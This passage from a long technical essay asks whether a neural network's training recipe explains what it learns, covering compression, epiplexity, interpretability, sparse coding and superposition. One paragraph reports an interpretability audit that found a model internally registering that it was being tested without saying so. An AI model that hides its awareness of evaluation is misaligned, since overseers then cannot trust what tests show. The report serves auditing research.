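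This compression depends on the labels having a pattern. Networks can memorise randomly assigned labels, but Blier and Ollivier show that no code can shorten such labels appreciably. The chance of saving more than 21 bits on the whole set is below one in a million. Lillicrap and Kording are therefore right that arbitrary facts don't compress. The labels of real photographs are less arbitrary, since prequential coding reduced the description length of the CIFAR-10 labels by 73%.

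How much of the message describes the network rather than the labels? The usual estimate is a subtraction:

R = L(prequential) − L(final)

L(final) is the cost of sending the same labels with the finished network. If that network assigns a probability close to 1 to every training label, L(final) is close to zero and nearly the whole message counts as a description of the network. Finzi and colleagues warn that both terms are only upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, so the difference between them might be too low. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a partial justification by proving that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, R is on average at least the description length of the weights, measured with a code suited to the weights that the recipe tends to produce. In their experiments on two sets of photographs,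 R also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones.

A language model is trained without separate labels, so Alice would have to send the text itself. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Requential Coding* with models of 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens. The prequential code was longer than the weights at 32 bits each, so the recipe was the longer description in a measured case too.

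Their alternative does not encode the exact text. A student network generates candidate passages, and a teacher network, trained on real text, picks one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the same code and seed can regenerate the candidates, so the message only has to record which one the teacher picked. This takes few bits when the two networks already make similar predictions. The method used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding, and for language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the total came to around 1 bit per weight. However, the message lets the receiver rebuild only the student, which is an imperfect copy of the teacher.

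Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits than smaller models to reach the same level of performance. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has learned, and citing "millions of weights" overstates the problem. The problem remains, though, because at 1 bit per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would still need 1 GB, as much as a thousand novels of a million characters each.

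### Structure, noise and running time

Most of a training set consists of detail that no network could predict, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity to separate this noise from structure that a network can learn. Of all the programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

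|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the program that minimizes the sum, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is their time-bounded entropy. A long run of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. A string that repeats 01 has little entropy and little epiplexity.

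Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for English text, chess games and small photographs. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total in every case. Text had the most epiplexity, while over 99% of the information in the photographs was noise. This helps explain why a recipe can be so much longer than the weights it produces.

The time limit also reveals a gap in Lillicrap and Kording's argument. They hold that what the weights store comes from a complicated world, but AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess without any human games, by playing against itself starting from only the rules. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the bound above the weights have a short description too, even though they take up megabytes. Go also has a short recipe for perfect play, examining every possible continuation, but nobody could ever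 finish running it. Lillicrap and Kording exclude this recipe by asking for an *instantaneous* judgement of the position, so the part of Go that is hard to compress is playing well quickly.

A small experiment with cellular automata shows the same thing. The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues ran three of them for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly and learned nothing from rule 30. With rule 54 they improved slowly but steadily and learned a lot of structure. The three programs had the same length and ran for the same number of steps, so neither measure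 indicated how much there was to learn.

In another test with rule 54, models with a small computing budget seem to have learned a growing list of shapes that move across the row and of what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. The other models had to store more because they had less time to compute.

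### From short to understood

At the end of the prequential protocol, Bob has received a very short message and has a network that neither he nor Alice can explain. If comprehension means knowing how the network works, this counts against Chaitin's slogan "comprehension is compression", which Blier and Ollivier adopt.

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure called logical depth that captures what is missing. An object's logical depth is roughly the time that a program close to the shortest possible one takes to produce it. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just prints it. A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from that description takes a very long time.

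Trained networks are plausibly deep objects. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10²³. A person doing one operation per second would take over 10¹⁶ years. This is only an upper limit on the depth, since a faster program of similar length might exist. Still, someone who has read every line of the code has done none of this computation, and most of what distinguishes one trained network from another appears during training.

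In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), the philosophers Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl argue that the training process is hard to understand even for people who can watch all of it. They distinguish learning opacity from prediction opacity, the familiar problem of not knowing why a trained network gives the answers it does. Learning opacity means not understanding how the weights change during training or the surprising phenomena that result, such as networks that fit noisy data perfectly and still do well on new examples.

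Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. The first is sensitivity to the starting weights, as in the simple case of the objective (w² − 9)² from the first section. The second is feedback, since each step changes the weights from which the next gradient is calculated. The third is sensitivity to the data, which act as an environment. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn.

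This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to infer a network's properties from its training code, but some properties can still be predicted. If the objective is (w² − 9)², someone who doesn't know whether the weight will end at 3 or −3 can still predict that its square will end at 9. Similarly, weather forecasters can't predict rain on a given day next July, but they know that July will be warmer than January. Researchers have to investigate each property separately to find out how far training allows them to predict it.

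Lillicrap and Kording write that we "undeniably understand" the training code. We do understand the individual lines, and that gives engineers a reliable way to build and alter networks. This is the same practical knowledge, with the same limit, that Poggio's argument from engineering relied on.

### Partial descriptions

Lillicrap and Kording ask for a description that could replace the network. People who study circuits usually want less. To explain why a model gave a particular answer, they need only the parts that mattered for that answer. Lillicrap and Kording grant that incomplete models can be useful, for instance in predicting a person's eye movements, but in 2019 they thought that research on the insides of networks was far from helping anyone improve them.

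Descriptions of a trained network's internal activity have now helped people check the network in some cases. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the words alone. Training rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the descriptions while auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators had to identify what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Investigators with access to the descriptions did better than those without,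 and could succeed even when they had not seen the model's training data.

These descriptions are lossy, and the training objective doesn't require them to be true or even readable, so the team checked its findings with other methods. But the descriptions provide information about what the model registered during a particular test, which an investigator couldn't get from the training code alone.

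The larger hope of describing a whole network as a set of understandable mechanisms has lost some support. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures its progress by experiment.

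Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks tractable. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to difficulty, namely that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning and that recent incidents of misbehaviour need investigating now. The change in priorities is therefore only weak evidence that complete descriptions are impossible. The team also aims to use the tools of mechanistic explanation to anticipate how training will shape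 a model's alignment.

Cammarata (2026) remains hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata had helped make famous as a co-author of *Zoom In*. Many researchers took such units as a sign that networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room. Cammarata now attributes them to ordinary faults in the architecture and weak tools. After some standard improvements to the architecture, with the same data and the same number of weights, 99 to 100% of the units in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of units had one main job when positive and negative activity were counted separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's units interpretable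 by its most generous measure.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures. It also cites a companion result that removing the weakest 92% of unit activity in one kind of language model raised its error by only 2.9%. A description that ignored most unit activity could therefore still be fairly accurate.

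Even if Cammarata is right, a full description of the network would be understandable but long. Labeling a million units with ten words each would take ten million words, not counting any description of how the units interact. Lillicrap and Kording would be right that nobody can state such a network briefly, but their first premise would look doubtful, because nobody can state an encyclopedia briefly either, and people still learn from one by looking up the entry they need.

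## Deriving features from efficient and sparse coding

Networks trained on photographs develop edge detectors even when their objectives are very different. Neuroscientists had earlier asked why many cells in the visual cortex also respond to edges at a particular angle. Some tried to answer by writing down an objective and working out which features it would produce given the statistics of natural scenes. This work is the oldest case of deriving features from an objective, and it began with a proposal about saving nerve impulses.

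### Barlow's redundancy reduction

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) argued, as Marr later did, that researchers who study the senses need to ask what they are for. One of Barlow's suggestions was that the relays between the sense organs and the cortex recode messages to make them less redundant, while losing little information. Redundancy here has an exact meaning:

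redundancy = 1 − H/C

H is the rate at which the messages carry information, and C is the highest rate at which the nerve could carry it. Barlow assumed that a relay can lower C only by using fewer impulses, so the objective is to send the same information with as few impulses as possible.

Barlow's example is a relay with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. At any moment each fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't. There are four possible inputs and 24 ways of pairing them with the four possible outputs, none of which loses information. The cheapest pairings give the commonest input no impulses and the rarest input two. Suppose that B rarely fires without A:

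| Input | Frequency | Output | Impulses in | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 5% | Y alone | 2 | 1 |
| A alone | 4% | X alone | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | X and Y | 1 | 2 |

The average drops from 0.15 impulses to 0.11. Fibre Y now copies B, but X fires only when A and B differ, so we can't describe what it detects by looking at A or B separately. If we swap the frequencies of "A and B" and "B alone", the code with the fewest impulses on average passes both signals on unchanged. The objective is the same in both cases, so the frequencies alone determine what X detects.

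The number of possible codes soon becomes enormous as fibres are added, and Barlow accepted that genes, chance and "engineering difficulties" must narrow the choice. In machine learning terms, the relay also needs an inductive bias. Barlow later decided in *Redundancy reduction revisited* that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression but had been right about the importance of redundancy.

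### Predicting the filters of the retina

In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) turned the idea into a numerical prediction. They described images by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. Gradual shading has a low frequency and fine detail a high one. In natural scenes, the power at frequency f falls off roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. This means neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, which is a form of redundancy.

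A filter that multiplies the amplitude at each frequency f by f multiplies the power by f², so it flattens a 1/f² power spectrum. This flattening, called whitening, removes the correlations between pairs of points.

But whitening alone would work badly in an eye. Light arrives as separate photons, which adds noise with about the same power at all frequencies. Whitening gives the signal equal power at f = 1 and f = 10, but it makes the noise power 100 times greater at f = 10 than at f = 1. The predicted filter therefore suppresses noise first and then whitens. In bright light, its sensitivity rises with frequency up to a peak and then falls. In dim light, when more of the input is noise, the peak disappears and only coarse patterns get through.

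Retinas change in the same way as the light dims. In bright light, the predicted filter also has the layout of a retinal ganglion cell, one of the cells that send the eye's output to the brain. Light in a small central patch excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, compared the predictions with measurements of how much contrast people need to see patterns at different light levels, and found good agreement. Atick had to set a few constants, but none varied with the light level, so the theory could not have been adjusted to fit how the measurements changed with it. For single cells the agreement was only qualitative, which Atick expected because the calculation treated all cells as identical.

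Atick also applied the principle to colour. The pigments for red and green light overlap much more in primates than in goldfish. Their peaks are about 30 nanometres apart in one monkey and about 90 in goldfish. Typical primate cells take one colour from the centre and the other from the surround, whereas some goldfish cells compare red with green in both places. Atick derived both types from the same objective by changing one number, the correlation between the red and green signals. However, nobody had measured this correlation properly, so Atick chose plausible values. The primate result also depended on requiring all optic nerve fibres to carry equally strong signals.

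Later recordings only partly support the theory. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) tested for whitening in 152 salamander ganglion cells responding to natural films. The cells were less correlated than the scenes but still highly redundant, and the spectrum of their output was flatter than the input's but not flat. Graham, Chandler and Field (2006) pointed out that decorrelation is only one of two distinct hypotheses that would explain a flattened spectrum. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025) examined whether decorrelation survives the gaze shifts that dominate natural vision, and found redundancy.

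### Why whitening does not produce edge detectors

Whitening can't explain the edge detectors of the cortex, because it doesn't pick out one set of filters. Rotating a set of white outputs gives another set that is equally white. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, compare several solutions for the same photographs. One is a set of gratings that cover the whole image patch, another is a set of tiny centre-surround filters, and a third is a set of edge detectors. All of them remove the correlations between pairs of pixels.

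The gratings come from principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the data vary most. Scrambling the positions of the waves that make up a photograph turns it into shapeless noise with the same power spectrum, and principal components analysis gives the same gratings for both. Since the method gives the same result with or without edges, it cannot explain edge detectors. An objective that explains them has to depend on relationships among more than two pixels at a time.

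### Olshausen and Field's sparse code

Bruno Olshausen and David Field found such an objective in 1996. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field start from the conjecture that any natural image needs only a few elements out of a large set. They describe an image patch I as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ. The set of patterns is now usually called a dictionary. The cost to minimise is

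E = ‖I − Σᵢaᵢφᵢ‖² + λΣᵢS(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second term uses a function S to penalise activity, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. They tried several forms of S, including the absolute value |a| and log(1 + a²), with similar results. All of them favour activity concentrated in a few coefficients. For example, the coefficients (1, 1) and (√2, 0) have the same total power, but their absolute values add up to 2 and about 1.41, so the second pair receives a smaller penalty.

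Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm first keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients. A coefficient grows if its pattern matches the patch, and shrinks if overlapping patterns already account for the same part of it. The penalty also pulls every coefficient towards zero. The algorithm then keeps the coefficients fixed and changes the patterns by gradient descent:

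Δφᵢ = η⟨aᵢ(I − Î)⟩

Here Î is the reconstruction, η is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for an average over many patches. Each active pattern moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed. Olshausen and Field also controlled the length of the patterns. Otherwise the algorithm could have lowered the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the patterns longer and the coefficients smaller.

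The training data were patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. Each photograph was 512 pixels square and had been whitened and stripped of its finest detail. The dictionary's 192 patterns started at random values and settled after about 4,000 updates and 400,000 patches.

Nearly all the resulting patterns were localised (confined to a small part of the patch), oriented (elongated at a certain angle) and bandpass (limited to a range of spatial frequencies). Simple cells in the primary visual cortex have these properties, and no earlier learning algorithm had produced a complete set of filters with all three. Training also made the code sparser. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

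Olshausen and Field also ran the same algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images built from a few random bright pixels, and gratings from images built from a few gratings. From images built from a few overlapping Gabor patches, the striped patches described earlier, it learned Gabor patches. The sparse objective therefore recovers whatever sparse elements the data contain, which in natural photographs look like edges.

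### An example with two dictionaries

A much smaller example shows how the preferred features can depend on the data. Suppose every input is either (1, 0) or (1, 1), and the second occurs with frequency p. The dictionary has two patterns of length 1 at right angles to each other. It must reconstruct each input exactly, so the only quantity left to minimize is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

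The first option is to align the patterns with the axes, as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input (1, 0) then costs 1 and the input (1, 1) costs 2, for an average of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 2 = 1 + p

The second option is to rotate both patterns by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The input (1, 1) now needs only the first pattern, with a coefficient of √2. The input (1, 0) needs both, with coefficients of 1/√2 each, which also add up to √2. The average sum of the coefficients is therefore √2, about 1.41, whatever the value of p.

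The axes are the better dictionary when 1 + p is less than √2, or p is below about 0.41. Above that, the rotated patterns are better. No angle in between is better than both, so the best dictionary changes abruptly there. At p = 0.40 the best features are the two separate inputs, and at p = 0.43 they are the sum and difference of the inputs. Predicting the features therefore requires knowing p as well as the objective.

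The result also depends on requiring the patterns to be at right angles. Without this rule, the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 would each match one input, for an average cost of about 1 + 0.41p, which is lower than the cost of either of the other dictionaries at every p between 0 and 1. Olshausen and Field's algorithm had no such rule. In a neural network, restrictions of this kind belong to the architecture, so deriving features requires the architecture as well as the objective and the data.

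### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Olshausen and Field describe their patterns as "reasonably similar" to simple cells, but the two differ in bandwidth and shape. The patterns covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. The model also did not account for direction selectivity, the preference of some simple cells for movement in one direction, or for the more complex responses found at later stages of the visual pathway.

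Researchers later changed the model to resemble the cortex more closely. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined dictionaries with more patterns than the data have dimensions, which is more realistic because the visual cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres. A later sparse coding network, which limits how many units are active at once, reproduced the full variety of shapes found in simple cells. These changes improved the match, but each added a choice that modellers made after seeing the recordings, and fitting known features is weaker evidence than predicting them beforehand.

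The learning rule was another difficulty, because computing Î requires the activity and patterns of all the other units. Olshausen and Field thought a network could do this with local connections, but critics have objected that a synapse would need information about many distant neurons. Even if the critics are correct, the objective could still be right, since the brain might reach a similar result in another way.

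### Different objectives, similar filters

Bell and Sejnowski got edge detectors from an objective that does not mention sparseness. They assumed that independent causes combine to form each image patch, and looked for filters that recover them. Two outputs are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Their algorithm passes each filter's output through an S-shaped function and maximises the joint entropy of the results. For two outputs this is

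H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁; y₂)

The last term is the information that the outputs share, so raising the joint entropy tends to reduce the overlap between them.

They trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Most of the filters were local and oriented. Their outputs were also the sparsest of the three sets, with a kurtosis of 10.0, against 4.5 for the centre-surround filters and 3.7 for principal components.

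The two objectives are more closely related than they appear. Bell and Sejnowski explain that using their S-shaped function amounts to assuming that the independent causes are sparse. Other researchers have obtained oriented filters by searching for unusual distributions in the data, or by making each output hard to predict from the others. Training outputs to change slowly while a film plays has also produced edge-like responses. So has supervised classification, as in the first layer of the 2012 image network. Neuroscientists now also use such task-trained networks as models of the visual cortex.

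The main weakness of the approach is that several other objectives would also have produced filters resembling simple cells, so the resemblance to a sparse code doesn't show that the brain minimises Olshausen and Field's objective function. Even if it does, we couldn't tell from the resemblance whether evolution or the animal's own experience had done the optimising.

The evidence that the data shapes the features is stronger. The objectives vary, but they all produce edge detectors when applied to natural images. When Olshausen and Field changed the images but kept the objective, the features changed. This supports the first section's suggestion that natural photographs are a large part of the explanation.

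The learned filters also depend on how the images are preprocessed. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly very fine, whereas cells in the cortex cover several octaves of spatial frequency. When they ran their algorithm on Olshausen's photographs, which had been preprocessed differently, they got filters at several scales, much like Olshausen and Field's. So part of the apparent difference between the two objectives came from preprocessing.

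Researchers know an artificial network's training objective, so they don't have to infer it from the features. It is harder to determine whether they can predict the features from the objective and the data.

### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a network small enough to make this possible. It squeezes n input features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to reconstruct them:

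x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column is the direction that represents one feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The objective is the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance. Sparsity is how often a feature is absent from the data.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than dimensions superposition.

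We can see why with two features and one dimension. Suppose the network stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. If only the first is present, with a value of 0.8, the stored value is 0.8. The network reconstructs the first feature as 0.8 and the second as ReLU(−0.8), which is zero, so there is no error. If both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, the stored value is 0.3 and each reconstruction is off by 0.5, so sharing a dimension causes errors only when the features occur together.

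The alternative is to store only the first feature and always guess the average for the second. If each feature is present independently with probability q, and its value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected errors are easy to work out. The first feature has an importance of 1 and the second an importance of r:

- storing only the first: r(q/3 − q²/4)
- sharing the dimension: (1 + r)q²/6

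| How often each feature is present | Importance of the second | Error if the network stores only the first | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 20% of the time | 1 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 20% of the time | 0.1 | 0.0057 | 0.0073 |
| 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |

Sparsity makes sharing worthwhile, but a less important feature has to be sparser before the network represents it. In the five-feature network, the least important feature was missing at 80% sparsity and present at 90%.

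Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how much superposition can reduce the error when all features are equally important. They replaced ReLU with a power function, tᵐ, where m is odd. With d dimensions and features that are present with probability p, a network without superposition can reduce the error by an amount of order pd. For very sparse features, superposition raises this to order pdᵐ, which is roughly 100 times as much when d = 10 and m = 3, ignoring constants. A purely linear network gets no such gain from superposition. The proof concerns the best possible weights, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them.

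Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far their results extend to real networks. They offered superposition as an explanation for why some units respond to unrelated things. Cammarata now attributes these responses to faults in the architecture.

Sparse autoencoders apply the mathematics of sparse coding to the activity of a trained network. The features they find depend on their own objective as well as that activity, so they cannot explain why training gave the network those features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes how the sparsity penalty can make an autoencoder replace "animal" and "dog" with "animal except dog" and "dog", much as the dictionary with the lowest penalty in the earlier example had one pattern for (1, 0) and another for (1, 1).

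### When features occur together

The main toy experiments used features that occur independently, unlike words and objects. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network had to reconstruct that record from far fewer dimensions.

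When features are independent, overlap between them is noise that the network has to filter out. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap can help when features are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions are similar, the presence of one is evidence for the other. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

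Correlations also changed the overall arrangement. Related words formed clusters, and the months formed a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. Researchers had already seen such clusters and circles in language models, but the original account of superposition did not predict them.

The strength of these patterns depended on the architecture and the learning rule. Clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned at the larger size when training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Prieto and colleagues explain that filtering out the overlap needs a direction of about unit length for every stored feature, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of features. Weight decay favours using the correlations instead, because that needs a smaller sum, about equal to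 the number of dimensions.

Correlated data also make the result easier to predict. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment that trained ten networks from different seeds in each of several settings and compared the angles between their features. A score of 1 means that all the networks agreed. The average score was 0.17 or 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, between 0.25 and 0.47 with correlated pairs, and between 0.80 and 0.92 with correlations across all the features. This makes sense because correlations make some orders of five equally important features around a pentagon better than others, whereas if the features are independent, every order is equally good and the seed determines which one the network learns.

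However, the geometry alone does not show what caused it. Networks trained on clock arithmetic also arrange numbers in a circle, although the numbers in their training data are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the task, which the network solves by computing with sines and cosines. They also trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. Although no pair of cities appeared more than once, the network learned each city's coordinates, which form a map. They suggest checking whether the features occur together in the data, as the months do, before attributing a shape to correlations.

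## Predicting what is learned in cases that can be solved

Researchers have derived the circle of months and the circle of numbers in clock arithmetic from the training recipe. Such derivations need a network or a data set simple enough for someone to solve the equations of training. The simplest useful network can only multiply and add.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear step, such as ReLU, between them. The extra layers add nothing to what it can compute, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, but they change how it learns. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used a two-layer version to model how children acquire concepts. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and is trained to predict its properties.

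Suppose there are only two items, a canary and a salmon. They share four properties (both move, eat, breathe and have eyes), and each has one the other lacks (the canary flies and the salmon swims). A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into modes, each with a strength s. The first mode describes the average of the two animals and has a strength of 3. The second describes the difference between them and has a strength of 1.

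Training has to build up each mode from almost nothing. Let a be the strength that the network has acquired so far. In a two-layer network, a is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. If both weights equal w, then a = w², and gradient descent on the squared error gives τ dw/dt = w(s − a), where τ sets the time scale. It follows that

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first, because each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. It then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. The time needed to reach half strength from a starting value a₀ is

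t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

If both modes start at a strength of 0.01, the mode with s = 3 reaches half its final strength after about 0.95τ and the mode with s = 1 after about 2.3τ. When the s = 3 mode is half learned, the s = 1 mode has only reached 0.06.

The network therefore learns what animals have in common before it learns to tell them apart. Saxe and colleagues showed that the same holds for larger hierarchies. They generated data from a branching tree, in which properties pass down the branches with a small chance of changing, and found that broader distinctions always have greater strengths. A network trained on such data separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and individual species last. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, but the match is only qualitative.

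The equations also predict temporary mistakes. In the example with two animals, the network's score for "salmon can fly" is a₁/6 − a₂/2, where a₁ and a₂ are the acquired strengths of the two modes. The score rises to about 0.4 at 1.45τ, when the network has learned the average of the two animals but not the difference between them, and then returns to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who believe that worms have bones, though nobody taught them so.

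The order of learning depends on the network's depth, its starting weights and the objective, as well as on the data. A network with a single layer follows τ db/dt = s − b instead, and both modes reach half strength after about 0.69τ. If the deep network starts from 0.0001 instead of 0.01, its times become 1.7τ and 4.6τ, so the stages are further apart. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same equations to a simplified model of next-token prediction, and describes a reweighted squared error under which the network learns all the modes at once.

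*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) introduced this kind of solution to explain why the error of a deep network often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The solution assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate and uncorrelated inputs. Even then, it determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation. We can calculate how far apart the canary and the salmon will be in the hidden layer at any point in training, but not which units will respond to which animal, because that depends on the random seed.

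### Fourier features in modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p, as on a clock. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Interpretability researchers took apart networks trained on this task and found that they add by rotating around the circle of numbers. Each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the frequency k is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The score has its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the scores are:

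| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency picks the right answer, but only narrowly. All three together separate it clearly from every wrong one.

This is a mechanistic explanation, and other mechanisms would fit the same data. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training favours this one. Their network has one hidden layer, in which each unit adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the sum and multiplies the result by a weight for each answer c, giving (u_a + v_b)²w_c. Squaring helps because (cos x + cos y)² contains 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). The network needs the first term, the cosine of the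 sum, and the unwanted terms cancel across units with different offsets.

The argument rests on the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score, measured on the example where the gap is smallest. Doubling all the weights in this network multiplies every score by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. An earlier theorem covers training with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise the objective approach the largest possible margin for their size. Morwani and colleagues therefore only had to find which weights have the largest margin:

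1. No sum and no wrong answer is special, so they give all of them equal weight. The average margin then splits into a separate contribution from each unit.
2. A unit's contribution is a total over frequencies, in which each frequency adds the product of three amplitudes, one for each of u, v and w. The limit on the unit's size applies to the *squares* of the amplitudes, so it pays to concentrate. Spending a budget of 1 on one frequency gives a product of 0.19, whereas splitting it evenly between two gives a total of 0.14. The best units therefore use a single frequency.
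3. They combine such units into a network that has the same margin for every sum and every wrong answer. This proves that no network of the same size can do better, and that every optimal network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The units must square their inputs and have no biases (constants added to a unit's input), and there must be at least 4(p − 1) of them, or 280 when p = 71. The training data must include all p² sums. The penalty must also take an unusual form, which cubes the length of each unit's list of weights and adds up the cubes. Networks that met these conditions came close to the predicted margin when trained by gradient descent, and almost all their units had a single frequency. The proof does not cover networks with ReLU and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, but the prediction is still roughly right for them, since the main frequency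 typically carried about 90% of a unit's power.

Since the training data include every possible sum, the theorem cannot explain why networks trained on some sums get the others right. It also does not fully determine the algorithm, because networks can use the same Fourier features in different ways. The theorem covers only the end of training, but for a related network, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives the order in which the features appear. When some frequencies are stronger than others in the encoding of the numbers, the network learns them one at a time, strongest first, much as a deep linear network learns its modes.

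### Word vectors from word counts

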